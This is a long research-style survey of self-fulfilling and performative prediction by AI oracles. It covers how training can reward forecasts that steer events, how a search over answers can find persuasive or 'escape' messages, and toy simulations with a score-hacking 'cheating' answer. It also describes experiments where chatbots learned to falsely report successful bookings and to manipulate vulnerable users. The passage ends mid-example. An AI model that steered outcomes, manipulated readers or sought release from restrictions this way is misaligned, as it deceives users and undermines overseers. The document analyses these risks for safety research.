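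*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it. Much depends on whether training takes into account how the oracle's influence on events changes its score, or only corrects its errors afterwards. Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its released answers. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that even a training method with the right incentives might produce a system that pursues something else on new questions.

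## Would ordinary training teach an oracle to make self-fulfilling predictions?

Training gives an oracle no reward for influencing events if the outcomes used to grade it were settled before it answered, as they are in most current training. If people read an oracle's answers before the outcomes are settled, training can lead it to make self-fulfilling predictions, and some training methods would also reward it for steering events.

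### Training on answers that already exist

Developers train language models mainly on text that people have already written. The model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model would have given the actual next word a slightly higher probability. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, calls this "postdiction" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), because somebody probably wrote the next word years before the model predicted it.

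A developer could train a bank oracle in the same way on old records. The program gives the oracle the information available about a bank one January, has it estimate the bank's chance of surviving that year, and grades the estimate against what happened. The oracle's answer cannot change the record, so during training f(p) has the same value for every p, and the oracle can lower its expected loss only by reducing its error. If it gave sound banks a 2% chance of survival, it would be badly wrong about nearly all of them, because no depositors saw the figure and started a run that would have made it accurate.

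An oracle could still lower its penalty by tampering with the stored answers. Byrnes considers "row-hammering", in which a program accesses computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. Standard training uses backpropagation, which calculates from the model's equations how each weight affects the penalty. Those equations leave out electrical faults, so if a model started row-hammering by chance, backpropagation would be as likely to remove the behaviour as to improve it. A method that tried random changes and kept whatever lowered the penalty would improve it.

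But an oracle trained without any reward for influence can still use it. Once the oracle has readers, f is no longer flat, and a very capable system could work out that people react to forecasts even if nobody had ever reacted to its own. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), consider an oracle that has learned only to make its announcements match its beliefs. They model it as a game between two parts, one that sets the announcement equal to the current belief and one that revises the belief to allow for the announcement. Both parts stop making changes only at a fixed point. For the healthy bank, that could be 97% or 2%, depending on where the oracle started. They prefer this kind of oracle to one that maximises its score, but they think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

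Developers can also lose the protection of old records by retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced, as with the imagined intensive-care model that learned from deaths its own predictions had caused. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes this as a cycle in which each model affects the data used to train the next. If developers retrained a bank oracle every January on the previous year's bank failures, the records would be complete before training began, but the oracle's earlier predictions would have influenced them.

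### What gradient descent leaves out

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes a model's weights in whatever direction would have reduced its latest penalty. Even in online training, where people see the answers before the outcomes are known, it does not search for the answer that would score best. A commenter in a 2019 online discussion gave the example of a system that predicts an EU law on potatoes when the EU passes one on corn. The update makes "corn" more likely next time because that is what happened, without taking into account what would have happened after a different prediction.

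The Brier score shows exactly what the update leaves out. If the oracle announces p and the outcome is y (1 if the bank survives, 0 if it fails), the penalty is (p − y)². Gradient descent treats y as fixed and calculates that the penalty changes with p at the rate 2(p − y), which over many banks averages 2(p − f(p)). This is zero only at a fixed point. But the announcement also affects y, and the expected loss really changes at the rate

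2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The second term is the effect of steering. In the example with a slope of 0.4, an announcement of 80% makes the first term 0.24 and the second −0.24. These cancel, so an oracle that followed the whole expression would stay at 80%, the best-scoring answer. Gradient descent uses only the first term, so it lowers the forecast. At 60% the first term is zero and the second is −0.08, so gradient descent leaves the forecast unchanged, although a higher announcement would score better.

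Treutlein and Hudson call this a "stop-gradient", after an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as constant. They prove that, with small enough steps, forecasts that start close to a fixed point settle there if the slope of f is below 1. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the slope is 0.4 at 10%, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so training would end at 10% or 90%, as repeated corrections did.

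Sometimes the forecasts never settle. This happens with the regulator who rescues any bank whose announced chance of survival is below 60%. After forecasts below 60%, most banks survive and training raises the next forecast. After forecasts of 60% or more, most banks fail and training lowers it, so the forecast keeps hovering around 60%. About 60% of the banks survive overall, so the oracle's record looks accurate, even though each bank's real chance was either 95% with a rescue or 40% without one.

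The same reasoning applies to the system that outputs a plea for its operators to feed it nothing but zeros. The plea is a bad prediction of the text that comes next, so a training update makes it less likely. The zeros that follow are easy to predict, but gradient descent does not reinforce the plea for producing them.

Other training methods do reward influence. Treutlein and Hudson mention policy gradients, which sample answers and make the higher-scoring ones more likely, and Q-learning, which estimates a score for each possible answer and favours the highest. Another method they mention is to search over the settings of the training process and keep those with the lowest total loss. If developers release each answer and grade it on the outcome it produces, all of these methods favour 80% over 60% for the moderate bank. One therefore has to know how a training method turns prediction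 errors into changes in the oracle, not just that the oracle learns from its errors.

### Mistakes in the predictor's own reasoning

A system might mistakenly choose an answer based on the answer's effects, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Byrnes gave an example in 2019, in which researchers ask a system for a promising solar-cell material and then train it on articles about the material it names. Suppose the system assigns a 50% probability to pyrite being the answer and a 10% probability to seeing a confusing article. It then infers that naming pyrite always leads to a confusing article. It should raise the probability of a confusing article to 50%. Instead, it might lower the probability of pyrite to 10%, because it treats a sequence of events that ends in a confusing article as implausible. The answer's consequences would then have affected which answer it gave.

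Predictors have to look ahead. To guess whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an", a system needs some idea of the noun that follows. Byrnes worried that a system comparing whole continuations could easily underrate a correct beginning because the ending is unlikely. The commenter who had made the argument about gradient descent replied that language models learn the probability of each word from the words before it, and that nothing in this process would lower the probability of "pyrite" because of what came later. Byrnes agreed that the inference was illogical, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb could still make it. People make it too, as when they reject a forecast only because it would have bizarre consequences.

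By 2021 he was much less concerned. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* he puts the mistake on a "long boring list of possible reasoning errors" and expects a system to make it less often as it learns to monitor its own thinking. His aims had also changed since 2019, when he wanted an iron-clad guarantee that a pure predictor would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. Even an occasional error of this kind undermined that guarantee. He was now thinking of the predictor as one part of a larger system that also plans and acts, and he considered that larger system dangerous by default for other reasons. The error therefore matters more for an oracle than his later view might suggest, although his reason for expecting it to fade applies to oracles too. A system that keeps rejecting true explanations because of their odd consequences will make many bad predictions, and training penalises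 those.

### Learners that don't know their own influence

Vanessa Kosoy's two-outcome model shows how far a learner can drift toward self-fulfilling predictions without any such mistake. In the model, naming A makes A happen 99% of the time and naming B always makes B happen, but the predictor has no information about these effects. Kosoy had it name outcomes rather than report probabilities because a system that predicts something long, such as a president's speech, could not list the probability of every possible speech.

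If the predictor names B in a fraction b of rounds, then B happens in a fraction

b + 0.01(1 − b).

Each time it fully updates its estimate to match these results, the share of rounds in which it names A falls by 1% of its current value. It ends up always naming B, if it did not rule out any range of biases at the start.

How long this takes depends on how the predictor learns. If it gives every past round equal weight, each new round changes its estimate less and less, and halving the share of rounds in which it names A would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it had already seen. If it moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, halving that share would take about 700 rounds on average. The drift therefore matters in practice only for learners that give recent results more weight.

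The predictor stops predicting A entirely only because predictions of B always come true. If they came true 99.9% of the time, the predictor would settle on predicting B in about 91% of rounds, although predicting B every time would make it right slightly more often. The process favours the prediction that comes true more reliably but does not maximise accuracy, which fits the argument about gradient descent.

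Readers can strengthen this process, as the obliging man in Demski's example does. Gradient descent does not select predictions for their effects, but the man's habits favour the ones he can follow. Together they optimise for those predictions, although he does not intend this. Even if the argument about gradient descent is right about the learner, it does not settle which predictions will result when the learner and its readers interact.

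An oracle does not need to publish anything for this to happen. Byrnes imagines a model that learns from a stock ticker and related news while people secretly monitor its predictions. When it keeps predicting that a share price will rise, they conclude that the share is cheap and buy it, which raises the price. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Its predictions of falls then turn out wrong more often than its predictions of rises, and it gradually stops predicting that any price will fall.

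The program in this example grades the model only against prices that have already appeared on the ticker, but this doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions if somebody acted on the model's guess before the price was settled. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* suggests three ways to avoid the problem. People can permanently switch off learning before they look at the model's expectations, look but not act on them in ways that affect its later data, or tell the model what they saw and did, so that it learns that the price rose because they bought.

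Telling the model corrects its picture of the world, but a bank oracle that knows how depositors responded to its earlier forecasts can also learn f, which it needs to compare the effects of announcing 97% and 2%. Byrnes thought the drift was probably dangerous, but he could not think of a catastrophe arising from the stock-ticker case that didn't sound far-fetched.

### A disagreement about what training means

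John Maxwell thought that his "dualist" predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Commenting on Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden objected that training would favour a predictor that could think about its own behaviour and find fixed points, since its predictions would come true. They had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell meant training on a fixed collection of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden meant a predictor that makes forecasts about the real world and then learns from what happens next. Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained on fixed data and then frozen probably wouldn't behave as he feared. Maxwell said that Finnveden's version sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring.

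Finnveden added that developers might do the second kind of training while believing they were doing the first. The software, the penalty and the question-and-answer format of the data could all be the same. The only difference would be that people had seen the predictions before the answers existed. Maxwell still doubted that gradient descent would take the predictions' influence on the answers into account, but he accepted that a predictor with records of its own past forecasts might learn to make its forecasts more self-fulfilling.

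The later analysis by Treutlein and Hudson supports part of each position. Online gradient descent can lead to fixed points, as Finnveden expected, but it does not compare them or search for the best score. An algorithm that tries things until something works would favour whatever scored best, which for the moderate bank is the false forecast of 80%. Finnveden thought this kind of algorithm would look for fixed points too.

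### Early experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) tested whether changing the training method reveals hidden incentives, using small tasks in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now.

In one task, the learner repeatedly guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When this was added, learners in large populations often guessed above 0.5, because those whose earlier guesses had made the task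 easier scored better and were copied more often.

The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, it loses half a point immediately but gains a whole point at the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always have refused to cooperate. Population-based training again led it to cooperate. More surprisingly, Q-learning without population-based training did so in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. A Q-learner mostly repeats the move it currently rates highest, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before and was receiving the reward for that. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as refusing. So developers can try to build a myopic system and fail.

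The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier choices. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two small tasks but did not work well for the recommender.

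These systems were tiny by current standards, and the researchers built in the opportunities for influence. The results are good evidence that adding a layer of selection to a harmless training method can reward steering, but we can't use them to estimate how often this would happen with a large language model and real readers.

### How developers train AI forecasters now

Most AI forecasters have had no special training in forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), they are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process.

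Developers who train models to forecast mostly use questions that have already been resolved. Mantic, a British startup, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025, all after the model's knowledge cutoff. Mantic reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that the model's score on tournament questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where 0 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is the score for perfect foresight. The trained model did slightly better than the leading general models it was compared with.

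In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays old news, so that the model could search only articles available on the date of each forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also trained a smaller model on prediction-market questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes making training questions from daily news. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) hid later information from the model and rewarded its forecasts once the events had resolved.

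Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, often with policy gradients. These methods could reward a forecaster for steering events if people acted on its forecasts during training. They don't do so here because the events were over before training began, so the forecasts couldn't affect them. This protection comes from the data, so a developer who kept the same algorithm but published forecasts during training would lose it. Ye and colleagues prove that their way of comparing forecasts preserves the incentive to report honest probabilities, but their proof relies on the same condition, since it assumes that the forecasts are independent of the outcome given the evidence.

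*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the project closest to online training. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, and stores its forecasts. At 20:30 the next evening, it looks up the outcomes and trains the model on the questions that have resolved. The outcomes are unknown when the model answers, but the system can train on the forecasts without publishing them. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, which a forecast couldn't affect even if it were published. The training is live, but it isn't online in the sense that matters for an oracle, because the procedure doesn't depend on anybody reading the answers.

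Publishing the forecasts could change the incentives considerably, because training would then reward a forecast for making itself accurate and the others inaccurate. The system makes four forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. Suppose a developer did this for the healthy bank and published only one forecast. If the published forecast is 2% and starts a run, while the other three are 97%, its expected penalty is about 0.02, compared with about 0.92 for each of the others. Training therefore strongly reinforces the forecast that caused the run. It would also reinforce a published forecast of 97% if the other three were 2%.

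*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a borderline case, an agent that returns several times to an unresolved question, compares its earlier forecasts with newer evidence, and rewrites the guidance it keeps for later attempts. If people had acted on an earlier forecast, the newer evidence would include their reaction, and the agent might treat that reaction as something it had failed to foresee.

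Live tournaments mainly measure forecasters and do not train them. Metaculus (2026), which runs a large forecasting platform, says that its benchmark of open questions "cannot be trained on directly". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. But developers decide which versions of their systems to keep, which resembles a slow, manual form of population-based training. If they chose versions by their scores on published live forecasts, they could favour one that made events easier to predict. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes startups that instead re-run their bots on snapshots of past data, which today's forecasts cannot influence.

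However, people already act on these systems' forecasts. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in a major Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026, bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the market. Such bets can move the market price even when they don't affect the event. A system that learned from live prices while its owners traded on its forecasts would be in much the same position as Byrnes's stock-ticker model. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (2026) describes models that were first trained to predict Polymarket prices and later trained on the real-world outcomes of questions, which are usually much harder for traders to influence.

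## Would a search over possible answers find self-fulfilling or persuasive messages?

An oracle that compares several answers before giving one may choose an answer for its effects, even if its training never rewarded influence. Training on old records limits what the oracle learns, but the search runs each time someone asks a question and keeps the candidate that scores highest on some measure. If that measure depends on what readers will do, the search can favour a self-fulfilling forecast or a persuasive message. Whether it finds one depends on how common such answers are and how the search produces its candidates.

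### How an oracle might search

The simplest search samples several answers from a model and keeps the best. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a harmless version, in which a language model plays a reader with a particular profile and chooses among explanations of a fact-checker's verdict. The model is told to pick the explanation that would best help this reader understand and accept the verdict, and to favour faithful evidence over emotional pressure. The ranking deliberately counts the reader's reaction because an explanation is of little use if readers can't understand it.

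The same feature causes trouble in a forecast. For the bank with moderate depositors, where f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, only a forecast of 60% is accurate, but 80% gets the best expected Brier score. An oracle that ranks every whole percentage while treating the bank's chance as fixed at 60% announces 60%. If the ranking lets the chance move with the forecast, the oracle announces 80%. Both searches rank the same candidates, so the oracle is dishonest in the second only because that ranking counts what happens after people read the answer.

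A search may also take later events into account even if nobody asked it to. Byrnes's point that predictors have to look ahead applies well beyond the next word. A television viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame better, but has also implicitly predicted something about the next few minutes. Likewise, writing that Ahmed has just started singing a song implies a prediction about the time until the song ends. Some programs look ahead explicitly with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most likely ones.

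Byrnes worried about systems that compare whole texts in this way. He imagined one completing a sentence about a law the EU has just passed. The texts it compares might include an ordinary news report and the plea for its operators to feed it zeros, followed by the zeros.

Some invented numbers show how the plea could be more probable than an ordinary report. Suppose both texts are 200 words long, and the system gives each word of an ordinary report a probability of 10%. Any particular report then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Suppose the plea takes ten words, each with a probability of one in 10,000, and the other 190 words are zeros. Because the system expects its operators to give in, it gives each zero a probability of 99%. The whole text then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹, far higher than the report's, so a system that always outputs the single most likely text would output the plea.

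A commenter suggested drawing texts at random according to their probability. Any single ordinary report is improbable because there are so many, but the system would almost certainly write one of them. With the numbers above, it would write the plea about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Another commenter said that a system that learns only to predict the next word from earlier ones gains nothing by looking ahead. It might gain something if it also fills in blanks in the middle of texts, or searches for explanations of what it has read, because it could then check a candidate against the text that follows. This commenter still wasn't convinced that training would encourage strategic answers.

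John Maxwell described a search that can end at a fixed point even though the oracle never considers its own influence. Suppose the oracle forecasts whether a bank will survive by drafting a story about the coming year and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. During that year, a second oracle, famous for its accuracy, will publish its own forecast for the bank. A story is implausible if the second oracle is wrong or if depositors ignore it. The revisions may therefore end with the second oracle announcing a 97% chance of survival and the bank surviving, or with it announcing a 2% chance and the bank failing. Beam search could have the same result by discarding every draft in which the forecast proved false. Maxwell was not certain that revision would always work this way, since correcting one part of a story can make another part less plausible.

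A model may learn to search over possible answers even if developers don't build the search. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways a predictor could come to steer events, and the first is that the model compares predictions by their expected score, either by design or because it learned to. A model trained on old records could learn to choose the answer with the highest expected score or the answer that best fits the evidence. Both methods give the same answers on every old record, so training does not favour either. They diverge only once people start reading the forecasts, so testing the model on more old records will not reveal the difference.

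### Armstrong's simulation

Stuart Armstrong compared four oracles in a small simulation, and their results depended heavily on which answers they could consider. At each step the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, the world produces a number y, and the loss is (x − y)². The announcement affects both the average of y and how much y randomly varies around it. Two announcements, −2 and 4, are accurate on average. Announcing −2 gives y a standard deviation of 1, so the expected loss is 1, while announcing 4 gives a standard deviation of 4 and an expected loss of 16.

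An inaccurate answer can have a lower loss than either. If the oracle announces −2.5, y is always −3, so the error is always 0.5 and the loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also included a "cheating" answer, in a tiny region around 2.5, with a loss of zero. It represents an output that hacks the scoring system or tricks the people using the oracle.

| Oracle | How it chooses | What it settled on | Loss |
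|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | Starts at a random number, then announces the average of every y so far | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| 11 possible answers | Tries each whole number in turn for 1,000 steps, then repeats the one with the lowest average loss | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| 101 possible answers | Does the same with every tenth from −5.0 to 5.0 | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
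| Counterfactual | Averages only the results from steps when nobody read its answer | 1 | 0, leaving aside random variation |

Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and Armstrong ran each of the first two designs 1,000 times. The unaware oracle never settled at −2, the better of the two accurate answers, because its forecasts move away from that point on both sides, much as the newspaper's forecasts moved away from 60%. About 70% of the possible starting numbers lie above −2, and from there the forecasts usually climb to 4. The other forecasts fall to the lowest number allowed and would have kept falling without that limit. In both groups the average loss was higher after the oracle settled than early on, so its predictions got worse with experience.

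The oracle with 11 possible answers had learned from trials how each one scored, but it did not favor the self-fulfilling answer, −2. When it announced −2, y varied but was −2 on average. When it announced −3, y was always −4, so the prediction was always off by one. The two answers have the same expected loss, and the oracle chose between them more or less by chance. It never found the cheating answer, 2.5, because it could only give whole numbers.

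With 101 possible answers, the oracle found both −2.5 and 2.5, then repeated 2.5 for the rest of the run. The cheating answer didn't help the counterfactual oracle. At each step there was a one-in-ten chance that nobody would read its announcement, in which case the world behaved as if it had announced zero, and an unread answer can't trick anyone. Its estimate quickly reached 1, the correct average for the unread steps. When people do read an announcement of 1, the average result is 2, so they have to remember that the oracle is describing what would have happened had they not read it.

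In Armstrong's simulation, increasing the number of candidates from 11 to 101 lowered the oracle's loss and made its answer useless. But Armstrong decided where to put the cheating answer, and the oracle with 101 candidates could try each one about ten times, whereas no oracle can try every possible paragraph even once. The simulation is good evidence that an oracle that ranks answers by their results will keep a cheating answer once it has tried it, but almost no evidence about how often a real search would find one.

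### What random sampling can find

Sceptics doubt that a search would find such messages. In a 2019 discussion of Armstrong's oracle designs, one participant worried that an oracle giving random answers early in training might happen to produce an "escape message", which would persuade its readers to release it from its restrictions. Another replied that nothing pushed the oracle towards such messages, and that the probability of producing one by chance was "infinitesimal". The worry would be realistic only if there were some hidden pressure towards escape messages, or if they were unusually common among the answers that score well. The second participant thought both were conceivable but saw no reason to expect either, and the first came to agree.

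Nobody grades a counterfactual oracle on answers that people have read, so persuading a reader can't improve its score. The only danger is that it produces a persuasive message by accident. But an oracle that ranks its answers by what readers will do will rank a persuasive message above an ordinary one if its search finds both.

How often it would have both depends on how rare the message is. If a certain kind of answer makes up a fraction q of a model's samples, the chance that at least one of N samples is of that kind is

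1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If an oracle picks the best of 1,000 samples, a kind of message that occurs once in a million samples has only about a 0.1% chance of being among them. A kind that occurs once in a thousand has about a 63% chance. However good the ranking is, picking one answer out of 1,000 can make a kind of answer at most 1,000 times as common as it is among single samples.

These figures are more reassuring for a single question than for an oracle in wide use. If the oracle answers 10,000 questions and draws 1,000 samples for each, about ten of the 10 million samples will be one-in-a-million messages. But no realistic amount of use would be likely to produce a message like the ten-word plea, which under the earlier assumptions turns up once in 10⁴⁰ samples.

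Maxwell was more sceptical about self-fulfilling answers than persuasive ones. He argued that a predictor would not check its answers against their own effects, the way his stock analyst does, unless somebody built it to. He also argued that a predictor can't take its own answer into account while still working it out, because that would require time travel. Abram Demski replied that a predictor may become fairly good at guessing what it is about to predict.

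Maxwell later thought of a way for a predictor to approach a fixed point by accident. Suppose a predictor simulates itself, the simulated predictor does the same, and so on until the innermost simulation runs out of computing power and crashes. Each layer then predicts how people will respond to the prediction of the layer inside it. In the example with moderate depositors, suppose the bank has a 50% chance of surviving if the predictor crashes and announces nothing. The layer just outside the crash predicts 50%, and the layers around it predict 56%, 58.4% and 59.4%, approaching 60%. Nobody has to program a search for fixed points for this to happen, but the predictor must model how people respond to its answers, which a search that ranks candidates by their score after publication already does.

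### Search guided by a model of the reader

An oracle that can predict how people will react to a draft can improve it by making a small change, keeping the change if the predicted reaction improves, and repeating. Suppose that a persuasive message has ten sentences, that each sentence could take 1,000 forms, and that only one combination works. An oracle that guessed at random would face 10³⁰ possible combinations. If each correct sentence makes the simulated reader slightly more persuaded, the oracle can find the sentences one at a time in at most 10,000 trials. But if the message has no effect until all ten sentences are right, the predicted reactions don't show which changes help, and the oracle has to guess.

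Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether persuasion works by degrees, and one experiment suggests that at least some of it does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write two sales pitches for each product and asked 20 simulated customers to choose between them. They then trained the model on the pitch that most of the customers preferred. In another version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch, in effect giving it a rudimentary model of its readers. This version did slightly better on average.

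When real people compared product descriptions that one model wrote before and after training, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The share of that model's descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. When the researchers repeated the training with social media posts, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for another. So even choosing between two candidates at a time, with simulated readers as judges, can make messages somewhat more persuasive to real people. It often makes them less truthful too, though the rates of falsehood started low and did not rise in every case.

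A simulated reader is only useful to such a search if it resembles a real one. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded how people's beliefs changed after each message from an AI persuader and compared them with simulated readers. Language models that were just told to play a reader responded too readily to a naive persuader. A separate model scored how human each conversation looked, and gave these simulated readers about 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people. An oracle guided by such readers would partly be learning to persuade the simulation. However, the researchers also built a simulator that explicitly tracks a reader's beliefs, and it scored 81. Bad models of readers therefore offer some protection against this kind of search, but only until the models improve.

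Armstrong thought that whether an oracle gave very strange self-fulfilling answers would depend on whether such answers are more self-fulfilling than ordinary ones, and whether the oracle can explore them well enough to find them. In his most extreme example, the company owner asks for a forecast of next year's profit, and the oracle answers 192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, with each number replaced by the letter at that place in the alphabet, this spells SUPERINT. The owner takes it as advice to build a superintelligence, which then provides exactly the profit the oracle forecast. The oracle may have given this figure simply because it worked out that the figure would come true, even if it has no goal of creating a superintelligence.

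The example is implausible as a forecast of what an oracle would do, because the owner has to notice the code, take the advice, succeed, and end up with a machine that matches the figure to the penny. An ordinary forecast would surely be more reliable, so the first condition would normally fail. A random search would fail the second condition, because there are about 10¹⁴ sums below a trillion, counted in pennies. Only a system that understood both the alphabet code and the owner could construct this answer. Armstrong was still reluctant to trust intuition about the first condition, because in his perverse donor example a difference of one pound was enough to make zero the only accurate answer.

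Another participant in the 2019 discussion was more pessimistic about searches in general. They thought that an oracle that fully searches the consequences of its answers goes wrong about as badly as an AI that fully searches the consequences of its actions, and that safety then depends on the designers having overlooked nothing. This seems right for a system that can carry out such a search, but the sceptics' figures apply to systems that sample and rank answers, which is a much weaker process.

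### Learning in small steps

Armstrong accepted that an oracle that had only ever made standard predictions about the stock market was unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. He was more worried about gradual learning. People change their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so an oracle could learn which of these forecasts are most self-fulfilling. He expected forecasts of zero profit, which lead shareholders to close the company, to become quite standard. As the oracle learned how people respond, its stranger answers would develop from what it was already doing. One commenter objected that a simple predictor could not learn this, because its past data would contain no such answers. Armstrong replied that they would enter the data in small steps.

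Repeated selection can also make rare messages common. Suppose that developers sample two answers to each question, train the model to imitate the better one, and repeat the process with the retrained model. If a certain kind of message is always judged better, its share of the answers nearly doubles every round while it is rare. It could go from one in a million to about 65% after 20 rounds and over 98% after 22. The first round would need millions of samples, or the message would probably not appear. A message with a smaller advantage would take longer to spread.

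Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the training explored new answers only by sampling at random from the current model. The main model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tasks. In one task, users asked it to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and they rated it poorly if it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that the booking had succeeded or trying to talk them out of the trip. The researchers were surprised that it learned so quickly with so little exploration. They suggested that training had responded to subtle differences between answers that were all harmless at first.

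The model could also learn whom to influence. In a task about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning they would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking task's training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking instead.

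The researchers designed these simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded. The chatbot's reward also depended on approval rather than accuracy, so the experiment does not show that a forecaster would learn to manipulate. But it is some evidence that a process that explores only at random can get from ordinary answers to manipulative ones. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar shift in agents that revised their strategies solely to win contests, although agents that the researchers guided towards honesty could also win often.

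For forecasts, the nearest evidence is a toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions using a model's predictions for each, and training took account of how the predictions affected that choice. The model's predictions for the chosen actions became more accurate, but its accuracy over all eight actions rose briefly, then dropped sharply. The influence reinforced itself because the worse the prediction for an action, the more the model gained by steering the decision-maker away from it, and the less it gained by correcting the prediction if that made the action more likely to be chosen. Ordinary gradient descent leaves out the effect of predictions on the choice, so developers would see this behavior only if their methods rewarded influence.

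### Comparing the two targets

An oracle can very easily find a forecast that slightly influences events, without any theory of persuasion or skill with words. For the bank with moderate depositors, every whole percentage from 61% to 99% has a better expected score than the honest 60%. Those are 39 of the 101 forecasts the oracle could give, and it can compare all 101 instantly if it can predict how depositors react. For the healthy bank, it only has to compare 97% with 2%.

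Overriding a careful reader's judgement is much harder. The oracle has to build a message out of many parts for readers who may be suspicious, and it needs a good model of those readers to tell whether a draft is improving. Armstrong and O'Rorke deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release and the oracle is intelligent enough to choose it. This is a reasonable way to test a safety measure, but it does not establish that an oracle could find such a message or how likely the danger is.

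As one safety measure, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing the oracle only shorter ones. Such a limit could rule out every persuasive paragraph and still let the oracle announce 2%, because a whole percentage carries less than seven bits of information, far too little for an argument or a threat. They acknowledge that even very short answers could be self-fulfilling.

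Some answers fall between these extremes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may choose wording that makes the answer come true. The oracle that added a vivid account of ruined families to its 2% forecast did this. It only had to alarm some depositors who would otherwise have stayed, not overcome anybody's judgement. If one in a thousand of its draft explanations were that alarming, an oracle that drew 1,000 drafts would have at least one such draft about 63% of the time, and would pick it if it ranked drafts by the expected score of the forecast. An oracle that explains its forecasts could therefore start frightening its readers long before any search could find an escape message.

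## What do experiments on people and models show?

People sometimes change what they do just because they believe an AI has predicted it, even if nobody tells them the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a small-stakes version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

A participant sees two boxes, A and B, and can take both or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant knows these rules and that the contents of Box B are already fixed, but doesn't know the prediction.

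| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

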